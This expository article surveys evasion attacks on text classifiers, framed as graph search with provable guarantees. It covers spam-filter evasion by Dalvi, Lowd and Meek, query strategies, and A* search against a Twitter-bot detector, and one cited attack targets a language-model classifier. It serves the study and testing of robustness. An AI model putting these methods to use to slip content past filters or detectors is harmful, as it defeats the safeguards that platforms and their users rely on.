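# Graph search and provable guarantees in attacks on text classifiers

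## Evading a classifier as a search through edits

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and a large language model can also label text when asked. Mail services and social networks act on these labels automatically, which gives some people a reason to edit their text until the label changes. For example, a spammer might respell a word by hand to get past a filter.

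Researchers call this an evasion attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates early demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. The model under attack is called the target classifier. An adversarial example is an edited input that the target classifier mislabels and that meets the stated constraints, such as a limit of two changed words. The attacker may be hostile or may be a tester trying to find the weakness first, but the methods are the same.

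In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target classifier, including its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output, which may be a probability for each label or just the label itself. Having only the label makes the search much harder, because the attacker can't tell whether an edit has brought the text closer to a different label until the label changes. Few real attackers have white-box access, but Vassilev and colleagues say it is still worth studying because it tests a system against the worst case.

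An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, choosing the changes with the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest. Text cannot be changed in such small steps, because no word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "bad". In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) also point out that the standard numerical distances cannot define which edits are meaningful. An attacker on text has to choose edits from a list and combine them, so evasion becomes a search problem.

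### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks, describes each attack by four parts. The goal is either any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The permitted edits are the changes the attacker may make in a single step. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists synonyms, typing errors, look-alike characters, and replacement words suggested by a language model. The constraints are conditions that the edited text must meet, such as a minimum similarity to the original. The search algorithm determines which edits to try, and in what order.

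One of the 16 attacks, TextFooler, changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", and a sentiment classifier went from 99% confidence in a positive label to 100% confidence in a negative one. The attack could succeed by causing any wrong label. It replaced words with others that had similar numerical vectors, starting with the words that most influenced the classifier. Each replacement had to keep the same part of speech and meet a high similarity threshold.

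The goal, the edits and the constraints define the problem that the search algorithm is meant to solve. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) states this problem for an attacker who sees only labels. Given a classifier f and a text X with correct label y, the attacker must find X′ such that f(X′) ≠ y, while keeping the share of changed words at or below ρ and the similarity score at or above τ, and using at most B queries. In this field, a guarantee is a theorem about how well an algorithm solves such a problem.

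### A graph of edits

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, draw the problem as a transformation graph. Its nodes are the edit space, meaning every input that the attacker can reach from the original by permitted edits. Each single edit is an edge, and each edge has a weight ω, the cost of that edit. The cost can be a count of changes, a sum of money or some measure of lost meaning. The cost of a path is the sum of its edges:

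W(x₁ → x₂ → … → xₙ) = ω(x₁, x₂) + ω(x₂, x₃) + … + ω(xₙ₋₁, xₙ)

The minimal adversarial cost is the cost of the cheapest path from the original to any node where the label has changed.

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "Brilliant cast, gripping story" a score of 5. It labels a text positive when the score is above 0 and negative otherwise. The attacker may replace each word once, with one of two substitutes. Each replacement has a cost and lowers the score by a fixed amount.

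| Word | Substitute | Cost | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | superb | 1 | 1 |
| brilliant | bright | 3 | 4 |
| cast | ensemble | 1 | 0 |
| cast | troupe | 2 | 1 |
| gripping | absorbing | 1 | 3 |
| gripping | tense | 2 | 2 |
| story | tale | 1 | 2 |
| story | yarn | 2 | 1 |

Eight edges leave the original, one for each row. Taking the edge for "absorbing" and then the edge for "tale" lowers the score from 5 to 2 and then to 0, so "Brilliant cast, absorbing tale" gets a negative label at a path cost of 2. The minimal adversarial cost is 2 because no single replacement lowers the score by 5 and any two replacements cost at least 2.

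### Too many texts to try

The toy graph is small enough to check completely. Each of the four words has three options, including staying unchanged, which gives 3^4 = 81 texts, or 80 without the original. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the general count as (T + 1)^W − 1 variants for a text of W words with T substitutes for each. For 100 words and 10 substitutes, that is about 10^104. Trying them all at a billion queries a second would take about 10^95 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

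Counting paths instead of distinct texts overstates such numbers. In the toy graph, 632 sequences of replacements lead to the same 80 variants, because order does not affect the result. Kulynych and colleagues illustrate the danger of blind search with a toy bot detector that has two features, each adjustable by up to 30 steps, and calculate 4^30 nodes and 36 years of computing. That bound is very loose, because two features that each move at most 30 steps up or down give only 61 × 61 = 3,721 distinct accounts. The 10^104 above for text cannot be reduced this way, since it already counts distinct texts.

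Limiting the number of changes makes the search much smaller. If at most 3 of the 100 words may change, about 162 million variants remain. Someone who runs the classifier on their own machines can feasibly test them all, but an outsider with limited queries cannot. Recent experiments on black-box attacks often allow 100 queries per text.

Three basic algorithms recur in this literature.

Uniform-cost search examines texts in order of path cost, cheapest first, and stops at the first one whose label has changed. Everything it has not yet examined costs at least as much, so the answer must be a cheapest one. On the toy review it examines at most 14 of the 81 texts before it can stop. The price rises steeply with length. With 100 words, 10 substitutes each and a cost of 1 per swap, an evasion that needs three swaps has 496,001 cheaper texts ahead of it in the queue, counting the original. (A*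 search shortens the queue by adding an estimate of the cost still to come.)

Greedy search scores every available edit, makes the best one, and repeats without going back. Kulynych and colleagues call it hill climbing. If it scores edits by how much they reduce the classifier's confidence, greedy search on the toy review first picks "bright", which lowers the classifier's score by 4, and then "absorbing". It returns "Bright cast, absorbing story" at a cost of 4, twice the minimum. But it saves queries, needing at most 50,500 for the 100-word text even if it changes every word.

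Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step and extends all of them; with a beam width of one, it is greedy search. With a width of two, it keeps both "bright" and "absorbing" after the first step, so in the second it tests the pair "absorbing" and "tale", which changes the text less. Whether the search returns that pair depends on how it chooses among successful candidates. The version that Yoo and colleagues tested takes the candidate with the greatest effect on the classifier, which here is again the one that changes the text more. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, instead collect several successful texts and return the one most similar to the original.

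### Four guarantees

An optimality guarantee is a proof that the returned example has minimal adversarial cost, or a cost within a stated factor of the minimum. Uniform-cost search has such a guarantee. Greedy search can return good answers without one. Kulynych and colleagues' greedy search found a minimal-cost evasion of a Twitter-bot detector every time the goal was only to flip the label, but they could confirm this only because they had also run an optimal search. They also recast five earlier attacks on text as graph searches, and none of the five came with a proof of minimal cost.

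Often the attacker has a fixed allowance of edits and wants the greatest effect from it. An approximation guarantee is a proof that a method achieves at least a stated fraction of the best reachable value of the objective. In the toy review, if the attacker can make two replacements and the objective is the fall in score, the best reachable fall is 7, from "bright" and "absorbing". Greedy search finds this answer, which is optimal here even though it is twice the minimum under the other measure. An approximation guarantee also doesn't ensure evasion. A method that guarantees half of the best fall could return "Superb cast, absorbing story", which lowers the score by 4 but leaves the label positive.

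A validity guarantee is a proof that every returned example satisfies a stated constraint. Such a guarantee can be trivial to get. For example, a program can guarantee at most two changes by swapping words at random, discarding any text with more than two changes and returning the first success. This guarantee doesn't cover cost, so the program might well return "Bright troupe, gripping story", at a cost of 5. Uniform-cost search on the full toy graph is guaranteed to return the lowest-cost answer, but that answer, "Brilliant cast, absorbing tale", is invalid if the constraint is that the word "story" must stay.

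Morris and colleagues raise this objection against the software of Kulynych and colleagues, which they say cannot ensure that its examples satisfy a given constraint. The objection seems too strong when applied to the graph itself, since one can delete every node that breaks the constraint before the search begins. However, this works only when a program can check the constraint. For a condition such as "a reader would take it to mean the same", programs check a proxy constraint, a computable score that stands in for the real property, so the proof applies only to the score.

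The last of the four, a completeness guarantee, is a proof that if the method finds no adversarial example in the edit space, none exists there. Checking all 80 variants in alphabetical order is complete but does not guarantee optimality, since the first text on that list is "Bright cast, absorbing story", at a cost of 4. Greedy search is not complete. If the total cost is capped at 3, it uses the whole allowance on "bright", gets stuck at a score of 1 and reports failure, even though the graph contains an evasion at a cost of 2.

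Completeness matters most to anyone who wants to call a classifier robust. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack proves nothing unless the search method is complete. When a complete search fails, the、result is a certificate, a proof that no edit in a stated set changes the label of that input. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari find a similar asymmetry when a program searches a finite batch of paraphrases. Their mathematical model of the attack agrees with the finite search only if the batch fills the neighbourhood of the original text closely enough, a requirement known as a covering condition.

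### Coverage

One part of coverage is the range of edits, costs and classifiers that a method can handle. Uniform-cost search works with any positive edge costs and any classifier it can query, provided the graph is small enough. Other proofs hold only for particular kinds of classifier or cost.

The other part is the share of inputs on which the method succeeds, which varies widely. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaced words with near-synonyms, using only the label and at most 100 queries. Against Qwen2.5, a small language model not trained for the task, it changed the label on 93.5% of texts from a ten-topic Yahoo dataset. After the model was trained for the task, the figure was 46.2% on the Yahoo texts and 3.9% on Yelp reviews.

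A low success rate like the last one is weak evidence of robustness, because the method has no completeness guarantee. Chen and colleagues show that different attacks search the edits differently and succeed on different inputs, and that relatively weak attacks sometimes succeed on inputs that stronger ones miss. They therefore run several attacks in sequence on the same text. The success rate of any one attack is a lower bound on the share of inputs that an attacker could flip.

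An attack can also achieve high coverage with edits that are mostly invalid. In the experiments of Fazla and colleagues, beam search flipped nearly every label that an adversarially trained classifier gave on a fact-checking dataset. Human raters judged a sample of the edited texts, almost all from that setting, and found that 7% preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The sample provides little evidence about the other datasets, but on this one most of the flips were not valid adversarial examples because the edits did not preserve the meaning.

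### A guarantee holds for one edit space

Every guarantee above applies to a particular edit space, which someone has to choose. Kulynych and colleagues state that the transformation graph "has to be defined before running the attack". A proof that is correct for one graph can be irrelevant to another.

Suppose a typo costs 1 and the toy classifier has never seen the misspelling "briliant", so using it lowers the score by 5. The minimal adversarial cost is then 1. Uniform-cost search correctly found that no evasion using only synonym swaps costs less than 2, but its graph did not include misspellings, so the guarantee does not cover a spammer who can use them. Restricting the edits can raise the minimal cost. If "story" must stay, the minimal cost using synonym swaps rises from 2 to 4, and the greedy answer becomes one of the lowest-cost evasions.

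Completeness and coverage depend on the edit space in the same way. When Kulynych and colleagues limited the operator of a Twitter bot to changes that online services sell, such as extra tweets or likes, an evasion existed for 70% of the bot accounts. The share fell to 19% when the detector also had to be at least 75% confident that the account was human. Other kinds of edits might still have worked for the remaining accounts.

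This problem also affects comparisons between attacks. Yoo and colleagues observe that a looser definition of acceptable text adds candidates, which makes success more likely. Researchers who propose a new search algorithm often change the edits or constraints at the same time, so nobody can tell whether a higher success rate came from the better search or the looser rules.

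## Spam filters: near-cheapest evasion with a limited number of queries

The theory of minimal-cost evasion began with spam. By 2004 spammers were padding their messages with innocent words, and filter operators were rebuilding their filters by hand in response. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled this contest as a game in which every change to a message has a cost to the spammer, and worked out how each side should play.

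The filter in their game is naive Bayes, the standard spam filter at the time. It gives each word a weight, which is high if the word is more common in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the weights of the words in a message. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. The spammer has to lower the total by at least the excess, called the gap, as cheaply as possible:

minimise Σ Wⱼδⱼ subject to Σ Lⱼδⱼ ≥ gap

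Here δⱼ is 1 if the spammer makes change j and 0 if not, Wⱼ is the cost of the change, and Lⱼ is how far it lowers the total. A further constraint allows at most one change per word. The problem is an integer linear program. The review in the previous section is a small example, with eight possible changes and a gap of 5.

The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Dalvi and colleagues round the weights to whole numbers. Their program then goes through the words one at a time and records the lowest cost of closing each possible gap using only the words considered so far. The running time grows with the rounded gap multiplied by the number of possible changes. Finer rounding brings the answer as close to the true minimum as desired.

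They tested the attack on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Before the attack, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from a dictionary database, the filter missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues then adapted the filter to the attacks. The new filter estimates the probability that an incoming message is a disguised version of another spam message, and counts that towards the probability of spam. It missed 93 messages after the word-adding attack and 164 after the synonym attack, but it was built to counter exactly the attack it faced. When spammers and the filter kept adapting in turn, they never reached a stable state. Words that spammers added in one round became signs of spam,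 so spammers dropped them, and the words then stopped being signs of spam.

### Evasion without seeing the weights

The spammer in this game knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked what a spammer could achieve by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks. Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through.

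They introduced the term minimal adversarial cost, which they write as

MAC(c, a) = min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0

where c is the classifier, a is the cost function, and c(x) = 0 means that the filter lets x through. (A* search minimises the same quantity on a transformation graph.) A message is within a factor k of optimal if it gets through and costs at most k × MAC. Lowd and Meek then ask whether one algorithm can always find such a message, for every classifier in a family and every cost function of a given type, using only polynomially many queries. That means the number of queries may grow like a fixed power of the number of features, such as n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ. (It may also depend polynomially on the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the two starting messages.)

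The theorems concern linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The attacker's cost must also be a sum, in which the size of the change to each feature is multiplied by a constant for that feature.

If the features are continuous, the spammer can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost for any ε above zero, because changing a single feature is enough to reach that minimum. Suppose the total must fall by 6. One feature lowers it by 3 per unit of change at a cost of 1, and another lowers it by 4 per unit at a cost of 2. The first lowers the total by 3 per unit of cost and the second by only 2, so the minimum-cost evasion changes the first by two units and leaves the second alone.

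To find the best feature, the algorithm starts from the blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match the message that gets through, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have nonzero weight. The algorithm then uses binary search on that feature's value to bring the message almost to the decision boundary. Finally, it changes each of the other features until the label flips again, and the size of the change gives that feature's relative weight.

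This doesn't work if the features only record whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek prove that even finding out whether a given word can affect the label is NP-complete. For example, if a filter's weights are all whole numbers except for one word with a weight of 0.5, that word matters only in a message whose other weights add up exactly to the threshold. Finding such a message means solving the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem.

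A spammer can evade the filter with few changes without knowing every weight. If all changes count equally, Lowd and Meek's theorem for these Boolean features guarantees evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

### The algorithm on five words

The Boolean algorithm starts from the message that gets through and lists the ways in which it differs from the spam that the spammer would ideally send. It then shortens the list in two ways:

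1. It undoes each change in turn, and leaves it undone if the message still gets through.
2. It tries replacing each pair of remaining changes with a single change not on the list, and keeps the replacement if the message still gets through.

The algorithm repeats both steps until neither helps. Each success leaves one fewer change, so there can't be more successes than there were changes at the start.

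In an invented example, a spam message has a gap of 6, and the spammer can add any of five words. "Agenda", "lecture" and "minutes" each lower the total by 2, while "syntax" and "thesis" each lower it by 3. The spammer doesn't know these numbers, but knows that adding the first four words gets the message through.

Working alphabetically, the algorithm first removes "agenda". The other three words lower the total by 7, so the message still gets through. Removing any of those three would get it blocked. The algorithm then tries replacing both "lecture" and "minutes" with the single word "agenda", which fails, and then with "thesis", which works. This leaves only "syntax" and "thesis", and two words is the minimum because no single word lowers the total by 6.

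The result depends, however, on the order in which the algorithm tries removing words. If it tries "syntax" first, the message still gets through with "agenda", "lecture" and "minutes", which lower the total by exactly 6, so none of them can be removed. Replacing any two of them with either "syntax" or "thesis" would make the total reduction only 5, so the algorithm stops at three words, 1.5 times the minimum.

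The factor of 2 comes from the second step. Suppose the cheapest evasion uses m changes. Together they close the gap, so the best of them must close at least 1/m of it. Now suppose the algorithm has stopped with more than 2m changes. None of them can be undone, so if one is set aside, the rest fall short of closing the gap. But the rest number at least 2m, which makes at least m pairs, and so some pair closes less than 1/m of the gap. Replacing that pair with the best change from the cheapest evasion would still get the message through, so the algorithm would not have stopped. (If the two lists share some changes, the same argument applies to the ones they don't share.)

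This also shows why the costs must be equal. Replacing two changes with one always lowers the total cost when every change costs the same, but it could raise the total if the new change cost more than the two it replaced.

### Tests on Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. Training sets the maximum entropy filter's weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The filters used almost 290,000 features, and each blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer had a list of 23,000 dictionary words, 1,000 common words or 1,000 random words. Lowd and Meek ran each combination of filter and list 1,000 times, using a version of the algorithm that skips tests it can rule out.

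| Word list | Filter | Median changes (maximum) | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 (723) | 1.136 | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
| 23,000 dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 (49) | 1.167 | 119,000 (646,000) |
| 1,000 common | Naive Bayes | 34 (761) | 1.105 | 25,000 (656,000) |
| 1,000 common | Maximum entropy | 12 (72) | 1.108 | 10,000 (95,000) |
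| 1,000 random | Naive Bayes | 31 (759) | 1.120 | 23,000 (755,000) |
| 1,000 random | Maximum entropy | 12 (64) | 1.158 | 9,000 (78,000) |

The cost never exceeded 1.5 times the minimum, well within the guarantee. But even the lowest median number of queries, 9,000, is 90 times the 100 per text that recent black-box experiments often allow. The number of queries can still be large under a polynomial bound, which limits only how fast it grows.

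The table also leaves out the runs that failed at the start. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the spammer never found two messages that differed in one word and got different labels. The spammer could change only words in the body of the email, and other features, such as those from the subject line, sometimes decided the label. The theorem assumes that the spammer can test any combination of features, so it doesn't cover these runs.

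In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper on the same Hotmail data, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of innocent words that a spammer could reuse across many messages. Adding 30 words found with test queries got half of the blocked spam past either filter. Without queries, this took up to 150 words, chosen by comparing ordinary English with known spam. These attacks don't guarantee a limit on the changes needed for each message, but they are probably closer to what a spammer would want. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes before any attack, but it took fewer changes to evade, as the table shows, because it gave some words very large weights.

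### What the theorems assume

These results depend on the classifier being linear. Lowd and Meek describe a non-linear classifier that blocks everything except two particular messages. A spammer who starts with the more expensive of the two can find the cheaper one only by a lucky guess or by trying exponentially many combinations. The classifier is artificial, but it shows that no efficient method can work for every classifier.

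The cost model is also crude. Adding 23 words costs 23 whether they form a sentence or gibberish, though a reader might well object to gibberish. The spammer must also know which features the filter uses, and the filter must give consistent answers and stay the same throughout the attack. Lowd and Meek leave noisy and frequently retrained filters as open questions.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) relaxes the first assumption. It requires only that either the blocked or the permitted region be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear classifiers meet this condition, as does a detector that permits everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour. The paper's algorithms search directly for a cheap evasion, without estimating the whole boundary.

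Suppose that the blocked region is convex and the cost is again a weighted sum of changes. The points up to a given cost form a diamond-shaped body around the original, with two corners for each feature. If the filter blocks every corner, it also blocks everything inside, because the blocked region is convex, so the minimal cost is higher than the given cost. If any corner gets through, the minimal cost is at most the given cost. The algorithm narrows the range by repeating this test at intermediate costs. With 1,000 features, a minimum known to lie between 1 and 1,024, and a tolerance of 10%, it needs at most seven rounds of 2,000 queries, or 14,000 in total.

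Nelson and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least as many queries as there are features to give this guarantee. With 1,000 features, for example, an attacker limited to 100 queries cannot be guaranteed near-cheapest evasion against every classifier in this family. When the permitted region is the convex one, their method uses random sampling and succeeds only with high probability, and the number of queries it needs grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features.

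The choice of cost function can make the problem infeasible. If the blocked region is convex and the cost is ordinary straight-line distance, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features. For 100 features and a tolerance of 10%, the formula gives more than 10³⁷ queries in the worst case.

The extension is less useful for text because it assumes that features can take any real value. It therefore doesn't replace the theorem about words that are present or absent. Nelson and colleagues also note that a real attacker would have to write an email with the chosen feature values, which is generally difficult.

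### Training a filter against a limited spammer

Recent work has returned to designing filters that anticipate the spammer. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) formulate this as a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. The outer problem chooses the filter's weights, and the inner problem finds the spammer's best response to them. If several responses are equally good for the spammer, the program uses the one that harms the filter most.

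If such a model places no limits on the spammer's edits, the spammer may send nonsense. Benfield and colleagues give the example of a fake warning about a compromised account. A string of meaningless letters evaded their filter more convincingly than a sensible rewording did, but it would deceive no one. They therefore require the edited message to stay close to the original in cosine similarity, a score that compares the two texts' numerical vectors. The rewording scored 0.992 and the nonsense 0.735, so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude the nonsense. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) applies a related model to Ling-Spam, the collection that Dalvi and colleagues used, but penalises large changes instead of setting a threshold.

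Benfield and colleagues trained their filter on the 2,000 earliest messages in an email collection and tested it on later years. It beat an ordinary filter in every year. However, they report the best settings for each year separately, which makes the method look better than it would in practice, since nobody knows in advance which settings will suit next year's spam. Across 100 random starting points, the restricted version gave much more consistent results than an unrestricted one, which is better evidence for the restriction.

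The model doesn't guarantee an optimal solution for either side. The similarity constraint makes the problem non-convex, so the algorithm can be expected to find only a stationary point, which may not be the best solution. The simulated spammer also edits a vector of 512 numbers instead of words, and there may be no email that matches the vector it chooses.

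## A Twitter-bot detector: cheapest evasion found by A* search

Kulynych and colleagues search a transformation graph in which each step is an edit the attacker could make to a real input. Their A* search guarantees the minimum-cost evasion, but the attacker must know the classifier's weights. Lowd and Meek guaranteed a spammer who sees only the classifier's labels an evasion at no more than twice the minimum cost.

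The main test case is a detector of automated Twitter accounts, or bots. It uses facts about an account, such as how many tweets and replies it has posted, and ignores the wording of the tweets. The same search could run on a graph of edited sentences if the attacker had a suitable estimate of the remaining cost.

### Adding an estimate of the cost to come

Uniform-cost search spends much of its time on edits that lead nowhere, because it ranks inputs only by what they have cost so far. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A* search, which ranks each node n by

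priority(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost path found so far from the start to n, and the heuristic h(n) estimates the remaining cost. The algorithm repeatedly takes the node with the lowest g(n) + h(n) from the queue. If that node meets the goal, the search stops and returns it. Otherwise, the algorithm expands the node by generating its neighbours and adding them to the queue. With h = 0 everywhere, A* is uniform-cost search.

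A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Hart and colleagues give the example of a road map, where the straight-line distance to the destination is admissible because no road can be shorter.

Admissibility makes the answer optimal. Suppose the cheapest path costs C, and A* is about to return a goal that costs more than C. Some node on the cheapest path must still be in the queue, with its cost so far correctly recorded. Because the estimate of the remaining cost is never too high, the two add up to at most C, so A* would have taken this node before the goal. The proof also requires every edge to cost at least some fixed positive amount, since otherwise the search could go on forever along cheaper and cheaper edges.

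In their table of search algorithms, Kulynych and colleagues print the priority as the cost of the last edit plus h, which must be a slip. With h = 0, a search using that rule would follow five edits costing 1 each before trying a single edit that costs 3, and so return a path costing 5. Their results show that the experiments used the full path cost. All edits cost the same in the main experiment, so multiplying h by a constant would not have changed the order of the search under the printed rule, but it changed the running time enormously.

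### A lower bound for linear classifiers

To get an admissible heuristic, Kulynych and colleagues temporarily ignore the graph and work out how far an input would have to move to change its label if it could move in any direction by any amount. This distance is easier to compute, and it can't exceed the real distance through the graph, since an input that can move freely could also follow any of the graph's paths.

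The cost of an edit must be a norm of the change, meaning a measure of its length, written ‖x − x′‖. One example is the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the features. For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b, whose label changes when the score rises above 0, the heuristic is

h(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*

for an input that still has the original label, and 0 for one whose label has changed. The dual norm ‖w‖* is the most that the score can change per unit of cost. With L1 costs it equals the largest weight in absolute value, because the best use of one unit is to spend it all on the most influential feature. (Lowd and Meek relied on the same fact for continuous features.)

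The proof of admissibility has two steps. Take any path in the graph from x to an adversarial example x*. Its cost is the sum of the lengths of its edits, and a route through intermediate points is never shorter than the straight line, so the path costs at least ‖x − x*‖. Next, moving from x to x* must change the score by at least |f(x)|, because x* lies on the other side of the boundary. A move of that length can change the score by at most ‖w‖* × ‖x − x*‖. Together these give

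path cost ≥ ‖x − x*‖ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖* = h(x)

Suppose a detector has two features, a and b, and computes the score f = 2a + b − 5. It labels an account human when the score is above 0. The attacker starts at (0, 0) and can raise either feature by 1 at a cost of 1. The starting score is −5 and the largest weight is 2, so the heuristic at the start is 5/2 = 2.5.

| Node expanded | New nodes, with g + h |
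|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0): 1 + 1.5 = 2.5; (0, 1): 1 + 2 = 3 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0): 2 + 0.5 = 2.5; (1, 1): 2 + 1 = 3 |
| (2, 0) | (3, 0): 3 + 0 = 3; (2, 1): 3 + 0 = 3 |

Four nodes are now tied at 3. Hart and colleagues' algorithm breaks ties in favour of a goal, so it returns (3, 0), which has a score of 1 and a cost of 3. The node (2, 1) also has a cost of 3, but its score is exactly 0, which isn't enough to make it a goal.

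A* expands three nodes, while uniform-cost search has to expand all six that cost less than 3, including (0, 2), which A* never generates. If the attacker could also lower the features, uniform-cost search would expand 13 nodes, but A* would still expand only three, because every step away from the boundary raises the estimate.

Edits can have different costs. In the *Guide*, the manual for the trickster software that accompanies the research, a toy detector calls an account a bot if it has fewer likes than tweets. The example account starts with 15 tweets and 5 likes. Gaining a like costs 10, while losing a like, adding a tweet, or deleting a tweet costs 1. The cheapest evasion is to delete ten tweets, at a total cost of 10.

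The guide's example finds this without a heuristic, which means expanding the 100 accounts that cost less than 10. Sixteen of those have a negative number of likes, because nothing in the example's edit rules forbids it. The difference between tweets and likes would be an admissible heuristic, since each unit of cost reduces it by at most 1. With that heuristic, A* would expand only ten accounts. (The guide's own section on heuristics is still a placeholder.)

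### The detector and its graph

Kulynych and colleagues used Twitter accounts recorded in April 2016, which people had labelled as bots or humans. They took the 1,289 accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, trained on 1,160 of them and kept 129 for testing. The detector is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. It was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 65%. They attacked the 41 test accounts that the detector classified as bots.

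The detector uses eleven numbers about an account, including its age and its counts of tweets, retweets, replies and links, plus a list of the kinds of app used for posting. The researchers divided the values of each number into 20 buckets with roughly equal numbers of accounts. One edit moves one number up or down one bucket, or adds or removes one of six kinds of app.

The detector treats each bucket as a separate yes-or-no input. Each edit switches one input off and another on, which is an L1 change of 2, so the number of edits is half the path cost. Path costs have to come from the graph because the L1 distance between the first and last accounts doesn't reflect the number of edits between them. For example, moving a number up by four buckets takes four edits and has a path cost of 8, but the L1 distance is 2.

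The complete graph has up to 20^11 × 2^6 accounts, or about 10^16. Uniform-cost search is still feasible if the evasion is only a few edits away. For an account in the middle of all its ranges, 418 accounts lie within two edits, including the original, and about 4,000 lie within three.

### How many changes it takes

On average, 2.2 changes were enough to get an account labelled human, and 3.9 changes were needed to make the detector at least 75% confident in that label. In one case, the detector first gave an account a 12% probability of being human. To get a human label, the operator had to stop using one of three kinds of app and move the number of favourites up one bucket, which raised the probability to 54%.

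Another account went from 1% to 51% in five changes. Three replaced an automation app with two other kinds of app, one added replies, and one moved the account's age up a bucket. The age change could mean waiting three months but still counts as one change, so the fewest changes may not take the least time or effort.

Kulynych and colleagues assume that every chain of edits leads to a feasible account, but this is not quite certain. In the first example, one kind of app disappears from the list, but the feature that counts the account's apps stays in the same bucket. That is possible only if the bucket covers both the old and the new count, and the edit rules as described do not check this. The researchers did remove three features, including the ratio of followers to friends, because they couldn't calculate how the edits would affect them.

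A* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search when the goal was only to change the label, and 2 to 31 times fewer for the high-confidence goal. But calculating the heuristic takes time, and uniform-cost search sometimes finished first despite expanding more nodes. The researchers attribute this to their Python code.

The heuristic helps more the closer its estimate is to the true cost. With L1 costs, the average estimate across the dataset was 2.18, or about 1.1 edits. Measuring edits by straight-line distance or by the largest change to any one input left the lowest-cost evasions the same, but reduced the average estimates to about 0.37 and 0.06 of an edit, respectively. Estimates that low barely separate promising accounts from unpromising ones, so A* had to work through nearly every account at one cost before moving to the next, and it took as long as uniform-cost search.

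The heuristic's value at the start is the size of the smallest change that flips the label, when changes can go in any direction and be of any size. This is also the standard measure of robustness for image classifiers. For the most extreme accounts, the true minimal cost in the graph was 26 times higher than this measure for the basic goal and 486 times higher for the high-confidence goal. This is probably partly because an account just short of the boundary needs only a tiny continuous change, while an operator must make at least one whole edit. In the invented detector, (2, 1) lies exactly on the boundary, so its continuous distance is 0 and its minimal cost is 1. The continuous measure is a correct lower bound, but it can make a detector look much easier to evade than it is.

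### A weaker guarantee in exchange for speed

Weighted A* ranks nodes by g + εh, with ε greater than 1. This favours nodes that look close to a goal, so the search tends to reach a goal sooner. The answer may not be the cheapest, but it costs at most ε times the minimum cost C. The earlier proof needs only one change. The waiting node on the cheapest path now has priority g + εh ≤ ε(g + h) ≤ εC, so A* takes it before any goal that costs more than εC.

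Setting ε = 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude. Kulynych and colleagues tried values up to 10, and every evasion for the basic goal still had the minimal cost. For the high-confidence goal, a few evasions cost more, at most 1.2 times the minimum.

Weighting doesn't make the evasions found here any worse, but it does weaken the guarantee, so the paper's conclusion that weighting has no downside is only partly right. If a search with ε = 5 returns five changes or fewer, the guarantee implies only that the minimum is at least one change. We already knew that, because the original account doesn't have the label the attacker wants. Evasions here typically take two to four changes, so the guarantee usually adds no information.

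Greedy search, which has no guarantee, did about as well as weighted A* with ε = 10. Its evasions for the high-confidence goal cost at most 1.2 times the minimum. Random search returned evasions costing up to 11 times the minimum, so finding low-cost evasions was not trivial.

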